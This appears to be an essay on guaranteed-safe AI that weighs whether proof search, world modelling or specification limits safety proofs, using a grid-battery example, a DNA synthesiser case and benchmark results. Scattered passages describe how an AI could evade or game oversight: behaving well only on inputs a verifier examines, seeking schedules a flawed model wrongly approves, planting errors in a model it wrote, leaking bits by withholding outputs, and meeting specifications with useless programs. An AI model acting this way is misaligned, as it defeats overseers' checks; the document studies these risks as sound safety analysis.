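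Whether proof search is the bottleneck also depends on the model. Kimi K2.6, an open model, proved all 40 lemmas in a smaller test but often failed on proofs longer than about fifty lines, even with 30 retries. Claude wrote correct proofs of more than two hundred lines. Zhang and colleagues note that industrial users often need a model they can run on their own machines, for security and cost. A grid operator that is not allowed to send its control software to an outside company could therefore be limited by proof search when a competitor with fewer restrictions is not.

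Speed may also determine whether a proof is useful. Aria took about five minutes per Iris lemma on average, but one took 4.7 hours. In the battery example, the AI proposes a new schedule every 15 minutes, so a proof that takes hours would arrive too late for the command it was meant to check. A sensible approach is to prove a general theorem in advance and leave only a quick calculation for each command, such as evaluating an existing certificate at the current shortfall.

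Proof search is probably no longer the main bottleneck for software with well-chosen lemmas, at least for teams that can use the best models. The evidence is much weaker for software without such lemmas, because the success rates on whole tasks come from small programs.

### Certificates for physical and probabilistic systems

None of these results concerns a system like the one in the battery example, where the state can be continuous and the outcome random. For such a system, the prover has to find a certificate like V. Skill at finding logical arguments may help with that, but these results don't show that it does.

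In that example, one line of algebra was enough because the same calculation applies at every shortfall. Suppose instead that a neural network sets the battery's output from several hundred measurements. The chance of a rise then depends on all those measurements through millions of parameters, and there may be no formula for V that a person could write down or check by hand. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on a simple proof for every large system.

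The usual reply is to learn the certificate. A second neural network serves as V, and the search goes roughly like this:

1. Train V to meet the certificate's conditions at a sample of states.
2. Have a verifier look for any state, inside or outside the sample, where a condition fails.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the sample and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier shows that no such state exists.

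Nobody needs to understand V, but step 4 can take a lot of computation. Let g(x) be the expected change in V from state x, which must never be positive. Testing g at a million states doesn't rule out a violation between them. But if g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within distance r of a tested one, then it is enough for g to be at most −L × r at every tested state, because g can rise by at most L × r from the nearest tested state to any other state.

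The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of measurements. With 100 values for each measurement, two measurements need 10,000 tests and ten need 10^20. Better verifiers check whole regions at once and subdivide them only where they must, which helps a great deal in practice but doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case. The amount of computation needed for checking therefore depends on the form of the certificate. A written proof lists the steps to check, but a neural network used as V doesn't, so the trusted checker has to repeat most of the work unless the search also records why each region is safe.

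The margin L × r also weakens the guarantee. The best certificate in the battery example, with base 1.5, has an expected change of exactly zero. If the shortfall could take any value, a verifier that tests points would have to reject this certificate for any positive L. A base of 1.4 leaves some room, since each step multiplies V by 0.989 on average, but it raises the bound on the risk from 3.9% to 6.8%. An operator with a 5% ceiling would then refuse a schedule that is in fact acceptable.

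Learned certificates therefore show that a certificate can exist without a formula, but they don't show that a search will find a useful one for a large grid. Proof search may still be the bottleneck for continuous systems with many measurements, even with a perfect world model.

### Does undecidability rule the whole thing out?

Some critics think the search is hopeless in principle. They start from Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. To see why, suppose an algorithm could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. For any program P, we could write a new program that simulates P and then, if P finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the algorithm could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing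 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which has not been peer reviewed, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses this theorem to argue that no verifier for a fully general AI can be sound, complete (accepting every safe system) and tractable (finishing in reasonable time). He argues that the problem remains even though real computers are finite. One fixed finite system can be checked exhaustively, though perhaps only with an infeasible amount of computation, but no single algorithm can settle the question for all finite systems. He adds that no algorithm can always predict whether an AI that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next rewrite.

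A gatekeeper doesn't need completeness, because it can refuse any action that comes without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works, writing that the verifier "remains fast and tractable" but that safe actions are lost when their proofs are too complex. The remaining disagreement is about how many useful actions would be lost, which Rice's theorem doesn't determine. The theorem also doesn't rule out designing systems to be easy to verify. And it is about programs, whereas a gatekeeper checking a battery command for the next 15 minutes isn't judging a program.

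Self-modification can be handled the same way, by keeping the old version running until a checker accepts a proof for the new one. Gumbau Mezquita is right that this takes time, but his claim that the repeated check carries no general guarantee of correctness seems mistaken if a sound checker has accepted a proof. However, nobody can guarantee that the AI will find a proof for every safe rewrite.

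His argument that every practical verifier can be evaded has a similar weakness. He assumes that any verifier that finishes must work by observing a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Such a verifier can be evaded, because a system can behave well on exactly the inputs the verifier examines. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps, as the line of algebra for the battery did. Undecidability is a good reason to expect some refusals, but it doesn't imply that useful proofs are out of reach.

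### Signs that search is still binding

A team that keeps getting refusals needs to know whether a better prover would help. The following signs suggest that it would.

- **The certified risk is far above the simulated risk.** Running the world model many times estimates the risk without any proof. A better prover won't help if the simulated risk is itself above the ceiling. This test needs risks large enough to show up, since a one-in-a-million event takes millions of runs to see.
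- **A specialist can prove by hand what the AI could not,** using the same world model and specification.
- **More attempts or a stronger AI model get more actions through.** When ten times the computing power changes nothing, the cause probably lies elsewhere.
- **Failures cluster on long proofs** and become rarer when somebody supplies a lemma or an invariant.
- **Failed searches end without a counterexample.** A counterexample shows that the action breaks the specification within the world model, so the refusal was correct or the model allows too much.
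- **Proofs arrive after the action was due.**
- **The team keeps simplifying an accurate world model** because the prover cannot cope with the detail.
- **People still spend most of their hours on proofs and invariants,** and comparatively few on the model, the specification and review.

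## Judging whether world modelling is the bottleneck

Even a perfect prover can only prove theorems about the world model it is given. In the battery example, if the shortfall actually rises with probability 0.45 instead of the model's 0.40, the true risk is five times the certified risk, and more proving would not reveal the error. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI often expect it to fail at world modelling. They are probably right about some applications and wrong about others, depending on whether a model can leave a lot unspecified and still support a useful proof.

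### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if people managed to build it. The last column applies their levels to the grid.

| Level | World model | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller trained on old battery logs |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the frequency |
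| 2 | An AI that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by experts | An AI that proposes many models of demand and takes the operator's own model seriously |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which human experts have fully audited | Equations and probabilities that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Line equations with a proof that they follow from electromagnetism |
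| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never requests more than the battery's rated power, whatever the meters show" |

A *causal model* records which quantities tend to move together and also predicts what happens when somebody intervenes, for example by discharging a battery.

Level 5 ranks highest because the proof requires no assumptions about the system's surroundings. This mostly limits level 5 to guarantees about the system's own outputs. Nobody could prove at level 5 that a power line will never overload, because in some possible world the line is already overloaded.

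The scale ranks models by kind, not by accuracy. A fully audited model with one wrong probability may predict worse than an unreadable simulator trained on ten years of data. One system can also use models at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors but accept less rigour for anything social.

Level 4 is also disputed. Dalrymple and colleagues think that current physics is completely accurate within certain domains, so a proof could start from physical laws and require the system to stay inside those domains. They expect this to take immense computation, which they would reduce by stacking approximate models, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Omohundro defended the idea in the discussion under Dickson's essay, pointing out that every engineering discipline already has formal models based on physics. Another commenter replied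 that engineers choose their approximations case by case, fit them to measurements, and overbuild to absorb whatever the approximations miss. The commenter doubted that anyone who knew only quantum theory could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

That seems right as a description of engineering today. It makes level 3 the realistic target for most physical systems, where experts vouch for the equations but no proof connects them to fundamental physics.

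### Dickson's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro claimed in 2023 that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson spent most of an August 2024 essay attacking that claim.

Dickson begins with the fact that proofs are about symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify the lander's software. This guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

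The lander shows how little a software proof covers, but it doesn't show that a proof about the landing was impossible, because PropCheck never attempted one. Self-driving cars are better evidence for Dickson. Their makers have invested heavily and have strong reason to want a proof that the cars won't crash, but nobody has one. They can verify only claims about an approximate model of the road, over short periods.

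Dickson then argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. To predict whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, a modeller would have to know whose beliefs to model, which depends on whether the recipient will post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

A correct model would also need data about the starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of initial data only in a footnote and propose no solution.

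Finally, Dickson argues that AI will help much more with proving than with modelling. Experts have already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the models that these guarantees need. An AI as good as a human expert would add more expert hours, but he doubts that would be enough. He expects major help only from superintelligence, and by then it would be too late.

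This is the least convincing part of the argument. A thousand times as many expert hours should help a lot if modelling is limited by expert time, but much less if it is limited by experiments, since a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however skilled the analyst is. Expert time is mostly the limit in writing the equations for a regional grid, while experiments are mostly the limit in finding out what a new substance does to people.

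### When relocating the problem is progress

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes a chain that runs from the properties people want, through a specification and an implementation, to what happens in reality. He sees a substantial difficulty in every gap, and adds that reality is complicated and partly unknown. He thinks a world model doesn't close the last gap, between implementation and reality, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the world.

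Relocating a problem still helps if the new problem is easier. For the battery, the operator no longer has to ask whether a schedule will ever cause a blackout, only whether the probability of a rise is at most 0.45, which the operator can partly answer from records. For a chatbot, the question of whether an answer will mislead anyone becomes whether the model correctly describes everyone who might read the answer, which is harder than the original question.

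Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to people who think the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This helps only with uncertainty that someone has included in the model, and too much uncertainty can make the guarantee vacuous.

Another reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing avoids the problem, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, who also wants to write the beliefs down, as a list of threats with reasons for thinking that each would or wouldn't happen. A formal model takes more work than that list, so it needs some further advantage to justify building it.

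They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, accurate models of the world must be possible. But to cause harm, an AI needs to predict only one route to it, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

### Soundness without exactness

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers Dickson's demand for precision by arguing that a guarantee needs a sound world model, and that a sound model can be vague. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 49. The initial data can be imprecise too. A model that predicts exactly what will happen needs an exact starting state, but one that allows a range of outcomes can begin with a range of starting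 states.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for a model to be a sound abstraction of a real system. Suppose the real state of a power grid includes the current in every home, while the model records only that total demand is between 15 and 20 megawatts. After the real grid runs for one step, its new state can be described in the model's terms. The model is a sound abstraction if, starting from its own description of the original state, it always allows that result, though it may allow others as well.

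The shortfall example shows what this costs. Suppose the operator doesn't know the probability of a rise, but has good reason to believe that it never exceeds 0.45. The certificate

V(x) = (11/9)^(x−10)

covers every case. When the probability is 0.45, one step multiplies V on average by 0.45 × 11/9 + 0.55 × 9/11, which is 0.55 + 0.45, or exactly 1. When the probability is lower, the average is below 1, because the rises that make V larger happen less often. At the starting shortfall of 2, V is (9/11)^8, so the risk is at most 20%. The probability may even change from one quarter of an hour to the next, because of the weather or because somebody is trying to cause a blackout, and the bound still holds as long as it never exceeds 0.45.

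If the real probability is 0.40, the true risk is still 3.9%, but an operator with a 5% ceiling now has to refuse the schedule. A better prover can't help, because 20% is the exact risk at 0.45, which the model allows. The operator needs a tighter model, which requires learning more about the grid.

To certify a risk below 5%, the operator would have to establish that the probability of a rise is at most about 0.407. If the true probability is 0.40, this takes roughly 11,700 observations for 95% confidence, or four months at one every 15 minutes. Establishing that it is below 0.45 takes less than three days. Even 95% confidence is rather low here, because the 5% chance of getting the limit wrong is as large as the whole risk ceiling. For 99.9% confidence, the operator needs about 14 months of data, and the probability has to stay the same throughout, which won't happen on a real grid.

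A slightly wider range leaves the model sound but makes the guarantee useless. If the probability may be as high as 0.49, the best certified limit is 73%. If it may be 0.5, the shortfall is certain to reach 10 eventually, so the only valid limit is 100%.

Ammann suggests shorter guarantees as a way around the problem, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. If the probability may be as high as 0.5 but the guarantee covers only four hours, or 16 steps, the risk is at most 4.9%, and the operator can release the schedule for that long. The operator needs no information about the probability for the first hour and three quarters, which are certainly safe because the shortfall can't climb from 2 to 10 in fewer than eight steps.

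The difficulty comes at the end of the period, when the operator needs a new proof that starts from the current shortfall. If the shortfall has risen to 6, the risk over the next four hours could be 33%. The AI's schedule must then stop and a fallback controller take over.

### Human behaviour in the model

A grid model can avoid predicting individuals. Take 10,000 homes, each with a main fuse that allows 14 kilowatts. If the model lets every home do whatever its fuse permits, total demand can reach 140 megawatts, and probably no schedule is safe. Now suppose the homes use at most 1.5 kilowatts each on average and make their choices independently. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent quantities, limits the chance that the total is more than t kilowatts above its average to

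exp(−2t² / (n × c²))

where n is the number of homes and c is the most that one home can draw. With t = 5,000, n = 10,000 and c = 14, the chance that demand exceeds 20 megawatts at a given moment is less than one in a hundred billion. The model now allows a seventh as much demand in practice, without any theory of why people switch on their ovens.

The weak point is the assumption that homes use electricity independently of one another. If a cheap night tariff makes every electric car start charging at eleven o'clock, that assumption is false and the bound no longer holds. An engineer can add the tariff to the model, but only if someone thinks of it.

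Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but concedes that it is a poor fit for problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that don't average out. Ammann also doesn't expect it to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

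In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. He also complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the work is feasible, but AI in general when arguing that it is important. His first complaint is too sweeping, since the shortfall and household models are both useful and, on modest assumptions, sound. The second is fair, because a proof for a battery schedule does little to reduce the dangers of a chatbot, even if the same AI runs both.

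Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs from specifications), asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The question was relevant because Ammann had recommended the design for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. One can easily write a sound model of a reader by assuming that, after reading a message, a person may do anything a person can do. But under this model any message could lead to any harm, so the gatekeeper would have to block every message.

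Ammann's essay suggests a way to avoid modelling the reader. Suppose a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then send only that answer or nothing, so its choice carries at most one bit. For the battery, the task could be to find the cheapest schedule that respects the limits, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. If the AI has to submit 96 schedules a day, it could still send 96 bits by choosing which ones to withhold. That is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, far less than a persuasive essay.

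The method excludes any task with many acceptable answers, including most writing and advice. The same commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only where they could prove soundness and uniqueness. The value of the approach depends heavily on that fraction, which could be large in engineering and logistics and close to zero in work that consists of talking to people.

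### The DNA synthesiser as a test case

Machines that make DNA to order are useful in medicine and research, but someone could misuse them. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that an AI that designs biological molecules should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues describe both a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI that screens any sequence for possible harm to human health, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Participants in the later dispute often had different versions of these proposals in mind.

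Dickson considered the broad version and concluded that precise prediction would require its world model to simulate the whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replied that it would be enough to prove that a virus cannot enter human cells, which it must do to infect anyone, so nobody needs to predict the course of an illness. The model then has to cover only cell entry, and anything that might get in counts as dangerous. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful medical products, and that the wider defence system built around it is beyond current capabilities.

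This makes the model much smaller, but it also changes the specification from "harmless to people" to "unable to infect them". Dickson had already noted that a virus is only one way a DNA sequence might cause harm. The smaller model can be sound for infection and still leave out the other kinds of harm.

Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's essay, writing that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would provably refuse everything else. The phrase "provably safe for humans" in the 2023 paper suggests something more ambitious, so the critics' reading was reasonable. But the list is the better proposal, because its world model has to describe only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. A buyer would still need to know that the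 proof applies to the physical machine they have.

| Version | What the proof must show | What the world model must cover | What people must decide without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for humans | No product harms anyone | Effects on the whole body over years | What counts as harm |
| Unable to infect | No product can enter a human cell | That one event | Whether to accept other risks, and which useful products to give up |
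| Banned list | The machine makes nothing on the list | The machine | Whether the list includes everything dangerous |
| Approved list | The machine makes only what is on the list | The machine | Whether everything on the list is safe |

The two lists need about the same world model but fail differently. A machine with a banned list will make a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of, while one with an approved list will refuse a useful sequence until the board approves it, so researchers have to wait.

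World modelling is clearly the bottleneck for the first version and probably for the second. It mostly isn't for the lists, because experts must decide the hard biological questions outside the model, without help from the proof.

### World models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways for AI to take over some of the modelling. In one, a language model writes a *probabilistic program*, which is ordinary code that also makes random choices. Running it many times shows how often each outcome occurs. For the battery, it could be a few lines that add 1 to the shortfall with probability 0.40 and subtract 1 otherwise. People can read such a program and correct it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties, and would put the program at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

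The other way is to learn the model from data. Many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the AI keep many theories and weight each by how well it explains the data. Suppose the AI gives 90% weight to the theory that the shortfall rises with probability 0.40, and 10% to the theory that it rises with probability 0.45. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 5.5%. An operator with a 5% ceiling would refuse the schedule, although the risk under the likelier theory alone is only 3.9%. Exact calculations of this kind are usually far too slow for realistic sets of theories, so researchers approximate them with neural networks or random sampling. More computation brings the approximation closer to the right weights, but it doesn't help if the true theory isn't among the candidates.

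Ammann thinks AI modelling assistants are close. One piece of evidence is WorldCoder, a 2024 system in which a language model builds a world model by writing code and revising it as it interacts with its environment. The environments were simulations such as grid puzzles, whose rules are already short programs, so WorldCoder shows that an AI can recover rules that somebody wrote down. A power grid has no such list of rules, and the behaviour that matters most, such as how it responds to a once-in-a-century storm, may not appear in the data.

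Google DeepMind trained its table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Ammann reports that an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a rough model can support good performance, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so it could still leave out something dangerous.

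There is a deeper reason to expect AI to improve faster at proving than at modelling. A proof checker can test an AI's attempts without human help, but no program can do the same for a world model. Developers can compare a model's predictions with past data, but data from calm weather won't reveal that the model omits line failures in storms. This gives Dickson's last step some support, even if his reasoning about expert hours doesn't.

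A sound model also matters more when a capable AI chooses the actions. Suppose a world model wrongly approves one schedule in 10,000. An AI that proposes 96 schedules a day without looking for such errors will hit one about every three and a half months. An AI with a different goal can search for wrongly approved schedules and propose one every time. If the same AI wrote the model, it could have put the error there. Ammann therefore wants human experts to write and audit the models with help from narrow AI systems, and opposes full automation. That is sensible, but it means experts' time will continue to limit how fast modelling can go.

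### Mistakes that a runtime monitor can catch

Some modelling mistakes are harmless if the operator notices them in time. The easiest to catch are those where a measurement breaks a hard limit in the model. If the model allows the shortfall to change by at most 1 per step and the meters show a change of 3, either the model or a meter is wrong, and that one reading is enough to trigger the fallback.

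Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose a storm raises the probability of a rise from 0.40 to 0.60. A monitor designed to detect this change could keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, after each rise and by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, after each fall. The monitor could raise an alarm when the score reaches 100. As long as the model is right, the average score stays at 1, so by the same reasoning that supports the certificates, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%.

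The score reaches 100 only after 12 more rises than falls. The shortfall started at 2, so by then it is 14, and the grid became unsafe at 10. The operator could set the alarm to go off when the shortfall reaches 8, but then it would also go off in 8.8% of the runs in which nothing is wrong, because tuning can reduce late alarms only by adding false ones.

A better monitor would track the conditions that cause the shortfall to change. If the figure of 0.40 depends on calm weather, the monitor can trigger the fallback when a storm is forecast, before the shortfall changes. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for self-driving cars, where monitors would check that the world model's assumptions about conditions such as road type and weather still hold. This works only for assumptions that somebody has identified and can measure.

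Some assumptions become false because the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. This change is slow, so a monitor that compares this month's near-misses with last year's has a good chance of catching it before many people are hurt.

Monitoring is of little use when the first visible sign of an error is the harm itself, so the world model has to be right before the system acts. If a DNA synthesiser makes something that its world model wrongly classifies as harmless, the product may have left the building long before anyone observes an effect. Similarly, once someone has read a persuasive message, it may be too late to prevent its effect.

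Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", which suggests more certainty than the design offers. It is a weak objection to the design itself, because the proof holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor is there to check the model during operation.

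### Signs that modelling is binding

Refusals, incidents and disagreements between experts can all show that a project needs a better world model more than a better prover:

- Simulations of the worst behaviour that the model allows already exceed the risk ceiling, although the operator doubts that the real system ever behaves that way.
- The prover keeps finding counterexamples that engineers consider impossible, such as every home drawing its maximum at once.
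- Two competent teams model the same system separately, and one model supports releasing an action while the other doesn't.
- The decision depends on a single assumption, and nobody can name an affordable measurement that would settle it.
- Guarantees are useful for an hour but vacuous for a day.
- The monitor often triggers the fallback, or investigations trace incidents to something that has no variable in the model.
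- The estimated chance that the model is wrong contributes more to the total risk than the certificate does.
- Safety depends on what particular people will believe or decide, and neither a physical limit nor averaging over many people narrows the possibilities.

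## Judging whether specification is the bottleneck

Even with an accurate world model and an AI that can prove any true statement about it, the grid operator can release a harmful schedule if the specification is wrong. This happened in the worked example, where the specification put the danger point at a shortfall of 10 although a hospital lost power at 8. Somebody who knew about the hospital could have corrected this by changing one number. For a chatbot or a household robot, it isn't clear that anyone could write the right specification.

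### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to write it. The last column applies their levels to the grid.

| Level | Specification | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The operator trusts the AI's training |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Engineers look at sample schedules and vote |
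| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Don't endanger anyone who depends on electricity" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | "No line carries more than its rated current" |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | "Never cut off a seriously ill person", where a network decides which homes qualify |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI-drafted rules for lines, hospitals and repairs, which engineers check one by one |
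| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | A full definition of the harm that a power failure can do |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The right balance between reliability, price, fairness and everything else |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding. A few of these may be enough for an AI that controls only batteries, because it can do harm in only a few ways. A general-purpose assistant can do harm in so many ways that it would need a specification near level 6 or 7, and nobody is close to writing one at level 7.

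Level 4 is a worse compromise than it looks because its proofs depend on the network. The proof in the table would show only that the schedule keeps the power on in every home the network has marked as containing a seriously ill person. If the network misses someone, that person could lose power even though the schedule meets the specification.

### Why "harm" resists formal statement

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. One difficulty is that "harm" is vague. A doctor's blunt advice may distress a patient but persuade him to stop smoking, and reasonable people disagree about whether it harmed him. People can leave such cases undecided in conversation, but a formal definition has to classify each one as harmful or harmless.

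Even with an agreed definition, the verifier would need a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on facts about the person who follows it. A dose that helps one patient may injure another with weak kidneys. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

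The usual solution is to use a proxy, something measurable that normally correlates with harm. For the grid, a natural proxy is the number of customers who lose power. If faults occur more or less at random, outages that affect more customers generally do more harm. But suppose the AI has to shed two megawatts of demand while keeping that number as low as possible. It can cut off either 1,333 homes that use 1.5 kilowatts each or one hospital. The hospital counts as one customer, so the AI cuts off the hospital. This illustrates *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

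Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring that an AI be able to satisfy a specification completely. An AI can fully satisfy "fewer than 100 customers lose power", whereas "as few customers as possible" rewards it for every further reduction. A limit therefore gives the AI less reason to exploit the proxy. But cutting off the hospital still satisfies the limit, so an AI with a different goal could do it, and so could an honest AI that found it convenient.

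Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult because different motives can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the records show that operators always cut off factories before homes. They may have cared more about the residents, or the factories may have had cheaper contracts. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters a great deal if the next customer to be cut off could be a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people usually can't interpret what such methods learn.

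### A sorting program that returns nothing

Specifications can also go wrong when nothing about the task is vague. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

An AI submits a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no positions, so no pair of positions can break the rule. The proof takes one line, and the checker rightly accepts it.

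The obvious fixes are also too weak. If the output must have the same length as the input, the program can turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, it can return [1, 1, 1]. The specification must also require the output to be a *rearrangement* of the input, with each number appearing the same number of times in both. If the output must be both sorted and a rearrangement, the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3].

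A reviewer could have found the gap without reading the program or the proof, by asking which useless outputs the specification allows. The empty list, a list of zeros and the unchanged input are good first guesses. A more systematic test is to introduce a small error into a correct output and check whether the specification rejects it.

Even experts can mistake an incomplete specification for a strong one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. An automated test that altered correct outputs exposed the problem.

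The corrected sorting specification still doesn't limit running time. A program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found the right one, but for 20 different numbers that means up to 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so the program would never finish in practice. *P³* (2026), which tests AI on writing verified code, notes that agents sometimes satisfy specifications with exponential-time programs when the benchmark sets no limit on running time.

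A safety specification can leave out some kinds of usefulness, because the operator will notice a useless program and stop using it, but it has to cover harm from doing too little. If the grid AI also controlled the circuit breakers, it could keep every line within its rating by disconnecting every customer.

### The argument from cheap proofs

In a May 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann claims that, as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", because people no longer have to judge the proofs, only whether the theorem was worth proving. Ammann wants tools that help people state requirements they only partly know, move between informal and formal versions, and find hidden assumptions.

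Automating proofs may also weaken a check on the specification. The seL4 team found bugs in its specification during years of proving by hand, and an AI that finishes in minutes may not give anyone the same understanding of what is being proved. If a specification demands too much, no proof exists, so the AI's failed attempts can still expose the mistake. But a specification that demands too little makes the proof easier, as with the empty list, so faster proving gives no warning of this more dangerous mistake.

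Ammann's argument shows that we end up having to trust the specification, but not that specifications are hard to get right. For example, ten engineers can read four rules about a battery in an afternoon. Specification becomes a bottleneck when the rules are long, when people disagree on them, or when AI produces thousands of proofs and each needs its own specification.

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, thinks this is already happening in software. A request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A human programmer might ask which, whereas an AI tends to choose the more common reading and write convincing code for it. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. He uses *intent formalization* for turning informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. He describes the lack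 of formal specifications as a key bottleneck because verification tools can't work without them. *Agents as Software* (2026) similarly describes the way people program software agents as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified".

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that writing a specification often takes more effort than verifying the program. In the seL4 project, however, the abstract specification took only a small fraction of the work. That fraction grows when proofs can be produced cheaply. Yang's team spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing specifications for 164 short functions, or roughly an hour each. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI took a median of 3.4 minutes to prove a theorem about a program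 of similar size, at a median cost of $1.20, which is far less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could infer the intended function of old software from its code, with help from the people who use it. That help is essential because a specification that comes from the code alone describes what the program does, including its bugs. A new program could then reproduce those bugs and still be proven to meet the specification.

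### What the benchmarks measured

Several groups have scored specification writing separately from proof writing. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 189 programming tasks in Lean. VeriContest followed in May 2026 with about a thousand competition problems in Rust, and Serbanuta and colleagues quote its results. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested AI agents on CLEVER, an older set of 161 tasks.

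| Benchmark | AI | Specifications | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | OpenAI o3 | 52.3% | 4.9% |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| CLEVER, as Sosso and colleagues retested it | Agents using three different models | Up to 98.8% | Up to 92.3% |

Proving looks like by far the larger obstacle in the first two rows, but the proof scores quickly went out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues, who build a commercial verifier, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from VeriContest. The comparison favors the newer model, because it had up to 40 official checks per theorem and used a different proof language, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt. The agents also received the specifications ready-made, so the result doesn't show how far the 48.3% would rise with similar effort.

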